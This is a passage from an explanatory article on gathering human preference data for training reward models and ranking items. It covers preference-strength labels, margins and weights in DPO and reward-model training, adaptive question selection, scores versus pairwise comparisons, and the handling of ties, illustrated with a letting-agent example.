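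A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had dropped the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. One possible reason is that a reward model with enough data can estimate the strength of many preferences from choices between similar pairs, just as choices between many flats can reveal the value of a water view. This wouldn't show which of two flaws people mind more if they reject both almost every time.

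Meta still asked Llama 3 labellers to grade the strength of their preferences on a four-level scale, but it trained only on pairs in the top two grades, "significantly better" and "better". This effectively gives clear preferences a weight of 1 and slight ones a weight of 0. The filter removes many noisy answers, but a pair that differs by a spelling mistake again counts as much as one that differs by a wrong dose if both pass.

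### Ratings against graded comparisons

Nvidia ran a closer test of the formats. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people rate two responses separately on five-point scales and then compare them using six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs.

The raw grades agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair, dropped pairs where even these differed widely, and finally dropped pairs with an average near zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, but much of this rise was inevitable because they had removed the answers that disagreed. The higher figure therefore doesn't show how reliable one person's grade is.

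They then trained reward models on the roughly 6,800 remaining pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better response is known. The last column is for the model that was first trained to predict the helpfulness ratings.

| Training data and method | From scratch | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 | 92.7 |
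| Comparisons with margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons with weights | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Margins made no difference to the models trained from scratch, while weights added 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that margins penalize the model for predictions that are already correct. If the model predicts a gap of 1 and the label is 3, the loss is 2.13 with a margin and 0.94 with a weight. The margin still pushes the prediction for that pair in the right direction, so any harm would have to come from neglecting other pairs.

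These differences are small. A score of about 92 on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of roughly half a point, and for each model the researchers reported whichever of several saved versions did best on RewardBench itself. The near-tie between ratings and weighted comparisons is perhaps more useful. It suggests that when the same people judge the same responses, the two formats produce about equally good reward models if training uses the strength of the comparisons. But people had already rated both responses when they compared them, and their grades correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Comparisons made without prior ratings might contain different information.

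Comparisons captured some preferences that ratings missed. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, people still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Coarse scales produce such ties, which may explain why combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone.

The advantage of weights almost disappeared when the researchers trained language models directly with DPO. The win rates on Arena-Hard were 52.8% without strength labels, 52.6% with margins and 52.9% with weights, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. Changing the training algorithm had a far larger effect. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the best reward model had a win rate of 85.0%.

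### Practice since 2025

Most developers who publish their methods still discard preference strength. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce ratings and graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected", and no method of using preference strength has become standard. The leading AI companies publish few details of how they use human judgements, so their practice may differ.

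However, public datasets increasingly include strength labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger successor to Nvidia's earlier dataset. It contains 40,476 pairs with the same six grades, from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The researchers again used weights to train reward models.

The new labels show how miscalibration can affect whole groups of workers. One company's labellers, who handled general, scientific and programming tasks, gave answers clustered around "better". Another's, who handled tasks in languages other than English, gave answers clustered around the middle of the scale. The researchers suspect that the first company may have trained its workers to make bolder judgements, although the second group may have had easier prompts with more similar responses. If one company's workers say "better" where another's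 say "slightly better", weighting by grade makes the bolder workers' comparisons count twice as much.

Other results since 2025 are mixed, and in the tests on MultiPref stated strength brought no statistically significant gain.

Benchmarks may also be a poor way to detect the benefit Whitfill and Slocum describe. RewardBench counts how often a reward model picks the better response, so choosing the response with the correct dose can count no more than choosing the one with the correct spelling. Small gains on such tests therefore don't refute the argument for strength labels. To test it, researchers would have to weight errors by how much they matter, using judgements of importance that didn't come from the training labels.

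### Strength without strength labels

Some researchers try to account for preference strength without asking people about it. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, use plain comparisons and assume that people differ in how sharply they distinguish between responses. DPO predicts a choice with probability σ(βΔ), where β is the same for every comparison. MixDPO averages this probability over a distribution of β values learned during training.

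This makes surprising answers change the model less. Suppose the person chose the response that the model predicts is much worse, with a gap of −3. With β fixed at 1, the model gives this choice a probability of 4.7%, and the push to change the gap is 0.95. If β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, the probability is 18% and the push is only 0.15. In effect, the answer counts as a weak preference that could have gone either way.

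The answer might instead reflect a strong preference that the model hasn't learned yet. MixDPO can't distinguish these cases, because it estimates how much preference strength varies across the dataset without data on which preferences are strong. It doesn't solve the problem of the spelling mistake and the wrong dose.

Imai and colleagues tested two versions, named after the distribution of β, on 425 prompts per dataset. PRISM contains more than 1,500 people's conversations about contested values, and Anthropic HH covers helpfulness and harmlessness. An AI judge compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training.

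| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did better than DPO in all four cases, although only the gain for Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. Imai and colleagues expected little benefit on that dataset because people's preferences in it seem more uniform, but this doesn't explain such large losses. A flexible assumption about strength can evidently make results worse when it isn't needed.

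### Asking which preference is stronger

Another approach collects information about strength using only ordinal questions. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing a judge two pairs of responses and asking which pair has the larger difference in quality. Suppes and Winet based their theory of utility on such judgements seventy years earlier.

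The two pairs can come from different prompts, so this method avoids the impossibility theorem. A judge could say that correcting the dose is a bigger improvement than correcting the spelling, without putting a number on either. During training, the gap the model currently predicts for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. If the model predicts a gap of 2 for the spelling correction, the loss pushes the gap for the dose correction above 2.

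No people took part in the tests. In the more realistic one, Chittepu and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4.1 to judge randomly matched pairs from a set of 5,000 preferences. They compared the method with margins and weights based on scores from other AI models. They used another reward model to measure how often each trained language model beat one trained with plain DPO.

| Use of strength | Wins against plain DPO | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
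|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | – | 62.8% |
| Margins from scores | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| Weights from scores | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| Which preference is stronger | 62.2% | 63.0% |

Comparing preferences produced the best responses but hardly changed accuracy. Weights gave the best accuracy but had no measurable effect on the responses, while margins improved the responses but reduced accuracy. In Nvidia's reward models, weights had done better than margins. The best way to use strength labels therefore seems to depend on the data and on whether the developer wants a model that judges responses well or one that writes them well.

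Chittepu and colleagues also found that a method using strength judgements can improve accuracy even when the judgements contribute nothing. In an experiment with more data, another way of matching the pairs raised accuracy to 80%, compared with 71% for plain DPO. When they replaced the strength judgements with random ones, accuracy rose slightly. The gain had come from how often weak preferences appeared in the training data, not from information about strength.

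With human judges, reading time could be the main obstacle. Each question involves four responses instead of two, and Chittepu and colleagues used about two such questions per preference. Counting the original comparison, judges who read everything afresh would read ten responses per preference instead of two. A developer could spend the same time on about five times as many plain comparisons, and no experiment has yet tested which approach produces the better model.

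## Which questions should a system ask, and how can a pilot decide the format?

Respondents have limited time, so anyone collecting their preferences has to choose which questions to ask. The best choice depends on what the answers are for.

### Start from the decision

If the renter can take only one flat, the letting agent only needs to find her favourite. Finding the best of 20 flats takes 19 comparisons if she answers without mistakes, because each comparison rules out one flat. Putting all 20 in order can take 62 or more, because there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders and each answer may rule out no more than half of those that remain. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) saves questions in this way when finding the AI response a user likes best among 20 candidates. The system keeps a current favourite, repeatedly compares it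 with other responses and never asks about the same pair twice.

Some decisions also depend on how strong a preference is. Suppose the renter can take the park flat now, or wait and have an even chance of getting the canal flat or the station flat. If she values the canal flat at 70, the park flat at 50 and the station flat at 20, waiting is worth 45 on average, so she should take the park flat. If she values the park flat at only 40, she should wait, although her ranking is the same. Strength also matters when a system has to trade a gain in one case against a gain in another, as with the spelling mistake and the wrong drug dose.

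The decision also determines which mistakes are worth preventing. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) describe two aims when choosing the best few items from a large pool. One is to maximise the chance of choosing exactly the right set, which makes every mistake equally bad. The other is to minimise the expected loss of value, so that taking the park flat instead of the canal flat loses 20 points and taking the station flat loses 50. They adopt the second aim, under which there is little reason to ask many questions about two flats that are almost equally good.

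### Which pairs to compare

In a comparison graph, each item is a point and each compared pair is joined by a line. The graph has to be connected, meaning that you can get from any item to any other by following the lines. If the renter only compares the canal flat with the park flat and one cottage with another, we can't tell from her answers whether she prefers the flats or the cottages.

Shah and colleagues worked out how accuracy depends on which pairs people compare, when n comparisons of d items are spread evenly over the chosen pairs. The total squared error is of order d²/n if people compare every pair, or if they compare every item with one central item (a star). The same holds for expanders, which are sparse graphs where each item has only a few partners but short routes connect all the items. The worst-case error is at least of order d³/n for a chain, where each item is compared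 only with its neighbours, and for two groups of items joined by a single pair.

We can calculate how much this matters with the rule that treats the comparisons as an electrical network. Assuming that all items have similar values, the table gives the average variance of the estimated difference between two items, relative to the variance when every pair is compared equally often.

| Comparison graph | 10 items | 100 items |
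|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Two groups joined by one pair | 2.5 | 14 |
| Chain | 3.7 | 34 |

Errors add up along a chain, so the estimates for distant items are poor. With two groups of 50, the joining pair gets only one comparison in 2,451, yet every estimate across the groups depends on it. Giving that pair a tenth of all the comparisons would reduce the 14 to about 1.7. A star works poorly when its central item is much better or worse than the rest, because nearly every comparison is then lopsided.

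Shah and colleagues also tested five graphs on Mechanical Turk, with tasks about the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. They recruited 140 workers per task and randomly assigned each to a chain, two joined groups, a grid, an expander or the complete graph. They estimated the values from the answers of five workers at a time. The complete graph did best overall and the chain did worst, broadly as the theory predicts.

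Comparing every pair is often impractical, but comparing half of them may be more than enough. The art experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each set of 50 paintings. Any two paintings were either compared directly or had both been compared with the same third painting. To check this design, the researchers had an AI model judge all the pairs. Rankings based on half of its answers had a correlation of 0.986 with rankings based on all of them. Accuracy levelled off well before the halfway point, so the experts could probably have saved many of their 108 hours.

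Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed for N items grows roughly as N log N, but they give no proof, and their evidence comes mainly from simulations of 2,048 to 32,768 items. They also collected 1,640 answers about how controversial 41 Twitter conversations were, and analysed subsets of 25 to 40 conversations. Over such a narrow range, N log N growth is hard to distinguish from simple proportionality, because going from 25 items to 40 requires 1.8 times as many comparisons under the first and 1.6 times as many under the second.

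Part of the reason for the logarithm may be that random selection leaves some items out. After 100 random comparisons among 100 items, about 13 items have not appeared, and it takes about 230 comparisons to reduce this to one. A system can avoid the problem by giving priority to neglected items. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) describes a survey that first pairs academic journals and other venues at random, favouring those with the fewest comparisons so far, and later concentrates on venues of similar rank.

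### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

That survey is a simple example of adaptive questioning, in which the system uses earlier answers to choose the next question. A more general method is to ask the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the renter's tastes were known.

Suppose the agent thinks the renter is equally likely to care mainly about light or mainly about quiet. He could ask her to compare a bright, noisy flat with a dark, quiet one. If she would choose the flat that suits her taste 90% of the time, his uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit, and it would be 0.47 bits if he knew her taste. Her answer therefore gives him 0.53 bits of information about her taste. If the two flats were nearly identical, he couldn't predict her answer even if he knew her taste, so he would learn almost nothing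 from it. A good question is one the renter can answer easily but whose answer the agent can't predict.

The system could instead try to prevent the worst mistake. It looks for two plausible views of what the person wants that would lead to very different choices, each bad if the other view were right. It then asks the person to compare the two choices.

Wilde and colleagues tried both methods in a driving simulation with ten features. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the simulated users' true weights after 20 questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

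| Choice of questions | Three answers | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Costliest mistake | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Most informative | 0.77 | 0.86 |

With three possible answers, choosing the most informative questions improved the estimates about as much as switching to a slider. The effect on the final decision was smaller. Random questions with three answers produced driving with 94% of the best possible value, and either adaptive method raised this to 97%. In the study with real people and a slider, Wilde and colleagues estimated that informative questions were about twice as likely as random ones to lead to the better-rated path, but the difference was borderline statistically significant.

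Adaptive questioning doesn't always help. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared an adaptive ranking method with counting wins, using 8 to 256 comparisons, and found almost no difference in accuracy. The adaptive method was conservative and left many pairs unresolved. It was also slower, because it had to wait for answers before choosing new questions, whereas people can answer a fixed list in parallel. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* reports better results for adaptive questioning, but only on simulated data.

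A method that looks only one question ahead can also give every question a value of zero. This happens, for example, if the agent is choosing a shortlist of three flats and no single answer could change his current three, even though several answers together might. Goldberger and Rudi avoid this by estimating how much each flat could contribute to a mistake. They set a cut-off that, on average, three flats exceed. For each flat on the shortlist, they calculate the expected shortfall below the cut-off, counting it as zero when the flat's value is above the cut-off. For each flat off the list, they calculate the expected excess above the cut-off in the same way.

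Suppose the agent estimates that a shortlisted flat is 5 points above the cut-off, with an uncertainty of 10 points. Its expected shortfall is about 2 points, and halving the uncertainty would reduce this to 0.4. For a flat 30 points above the cut-off, the expected shortfall is only 0.004 points, so asking about it again would achieve very little. The calculation has to ignore uncertainty that all the flats share. Scores can show that the flats are better in general than the agent thought, but this doesn't help him choose among them, and counting it as progress would overstate how useful scores are.

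### Scores first, comparisons later

Scores are good for sorting items roughly, and comparisons are good for separating close ones. A system can therefore collect a few scores for every item and then ask for comparisons between items whose order is still uncertain.

*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) tested this on Mechanical Turk with 40 squares of different sizes. Scoring the squares on a seven-point scale took 8 small tasks, each answered by five workers, and the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true one. Ranking overlapping groups of five squares produced a perfect order but took 78 tasks. The hybrid method started from the scores, then had workers rank five neighbouring squares at a time, moving along the list. Its correlation passed 0.95 with fewer than 30 extra tasks, so it used less than half as many tasks as full ranking. For animals sorted by size, 20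 rounds of ranking raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.90, although here it was measured against an order based on the workers' own comparisons.

Moving the groups along the list six places at a time worked best. Moving them five places worked badly because 40 is a multiple of 5, so every pass put each square in the same group.

In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, the best mix of ratings and comparisons depended on how much of the budget each used. Simulated evaluators gave the correct thumbs up or down 75% of the time and compared two random items correctly 85% of the time. The budget was enough for four ratings per item, and a comparison used as much of it as two or three ratings. The adaptive method used most of the first half of the budget for ratings, then switched to comparisons near the cut-off. Using ratings alone lost between 1.34 and 15.9 times as much value as the adaptive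 method. But ratings would probably have done better on a finer scale, because a thumbs up or down is the coarsest possible score.

When a comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. When a comparison used as much as three ratings, losses rose by 57 to 167% for the comparison-only method, but by only 43 to 88% for the mixture. A simple rule of splitting the budget equally between ratings and comparisons also did fairly well. The fully adaptive method beat this rule in 22 of 24 settings, by at most 29%.

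The adaptive method needs a reasonable estimate of people's accuracy. When the simulated evaluators were much more accurate than the method assumed, it reached high confidence too early and started asking for comparisons before it had ratings for enough items. Its losses were then 41% higher with 80 items, and 74% higher with 160, than with the true accuracy. Asking questions in batches also increased losses, by 5 to 8% with about 32 rounds and by 31 to 145% with only four.

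Scores can also provide a fixed scale, which comparisons lack. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* used comparisons to order the paintings and anchored the scale to paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. With these anchors, the final scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.28 without them. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because both methods pulled the same paintings towards the same scores.

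### A pilot for the letting agent

Suppose the agent wants to value several hundred flats and has to choose between scores and comparisons. A pilot can measure how noisy the answers are in each format and how long they take.

To measure the noise in scores, he asks people to score some flats twice. The experts who judged paintings had at least five other paintings between repeats, which makes it harder to remember the first score. Suppose the differences between a person's two scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Each difference contains the noise of two scores, so

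2σc² = 12² = 144, and σc² = 72.

To measure the noise in comparisons, he uses pairs that he knows to be 10 points apart. Suppose people choose the better flat 84% of the time. In the Thurstone model,

Φ(10/σo) = 0.84, so 10/σo ≈ 1 and σo² ≈ 100.

By the break-even rule for close pairs in a large set, comparisons give more information per minute if

time per comparison / time per score < (4/π) × 72/100 ≈ 0.92.

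If a score takes 10 seconds, a comparison has to take less than 9.2 seconds. The limit is more generous for small sets, at 1.02 for ten flats and 1.83 for two. It is stricter when the flats are further apart:

| Typical gap between compared flats | Better flat chosen | Comparisons win if they take less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.92 of the time of a score |
| 5 points | 69% | 0.84 |
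| 10 points | 84% | 0.63 |
| 20 points | 98% | 0.19 |

A system that selects close pairs can stay near the top of this table, which is another reason to begin with rough scores.

If the agent picks pairs because their scores happened to differ by 10 points, some of that difference will be noise and the true gap will tend to be smaller. With a true gap of 8 points, 84% correct would mean that σo² is about 64, but he would calculate 100 and underrate comparisons. He should choose the pairs using one set of scores and measure each gap with the average of many new scores.

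A small pilot also gives only a rough answer. With 50 repeated scores and 100 independent comparisons, the limit of 0.92 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1.9. That is precise enough to choose a format if comparisons take a third as long as scores, or three times as long. If the times are similar, the agent would need a much larger pilot to find the better format, but would also lose less by choosing the wrong one.

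Retests don't detect stable miscalibration, because a renter's personal shift cancels out of the difference between her two scores. To detect such shifts, the agent needs several people to score the same flats. Suppose the shifts have a standard deviation of 6 points. If different people will score different flats in the main study, the variance of a score is then 72 + 36 = 108, and the limit for close pairs rises from 0.92 to about 1.38. For those pairs, comparisons would be the better choice even if they took somewhat longer than scores. The shifts can be large in practice. The art experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on the five-point scale, although this may be partly because they judged different sets of paintings.

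*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* recommends a simpler pilot for people who only need an order. Workers score and compare a random sample of ten items. If the workers hardly agree in their comparisons, the question may be too vague to produce any order. If they do agree, scores are the cheaper choice when they give a similar order, and comparisons are safer when they don't. However, people can agree to some extent even on a meaningless question. When workers compared animals by how much they belonged on Saturn, they agreed more than random answers would, and consistently judged the Komodo dragon well suited to Saturn. A rock included among the animals came near the beginning of the order in one run, in the middle in another and at the end in a third.

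### Recording ties, refusals and doubt

A tie tells the researcher that two options are close. In Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* uses, the probability of a tie between options with worths w₁ and w₂ is

ν√(w₁w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + ν√(w₁w₂)),

where ν measures how readily people declare ties. With ν = 1, two equal options tie a third of the time. If one has 100 times the worth of the other, they tie only 9% of the time. People differ in how readily they use the answer, and the art experts' tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7%. Experts with more ties also tended to agree less with the group. In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' simulations, a moderate number of ties improved accuracy, while a large number reduced it.

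*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties when calculating how many judgements are needed to tell two AI models apart, and describes this as a best case. If 40% of answers are ties, getting 1,000 decisive answers takes about 1,670 questions. Discarding ties can also make a preference look more widespread than it is. If 24 of 100 people prefer model A, 16 prefer model B and 60 have no preference, A wins 60% of the decisive answers, although only 24% of people prefer it.

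"No preference" can also hide different opinions. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, replaces it with "both good" and "both bad". Suppose 100 renters compare the station flat with a basement. If 25 choose the station flat, 15 choose the basement and 60 say both are bad, the agent learns he needs to find other flats. If he records the 60 as missing, he may conclude that the station flat is fairly popular. He should also keep "I can't tell" and "I'd rather not answer" separate from ties, since neither means the options are equally good. People who refuse may differ from those who answer, so the agent should check whether refusals are more common for particular flats or groups of renters. An undo button, like the one in the survey of academic venues, lets people correct slips before the slips enter the data.

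The final estimates need a measure of uncertainty too. The speech study resampled its answers 500 times, refitted the Bradley–Terry model each time and used the spread of the results to calculate 95% intervals. It ranked one system above another only if their intervals did not overlap. This rule is cautious because two equally precise and independent estimates must be about 40% further apart to pass it than to pass an ordinary significance test. When each person answers many questions, as in that study, researchers should resample whole people instead of single answers. Otherwise, 150 answers from one listener are treated like answers from 150 listeners, and the intervals will usually be too narrow.
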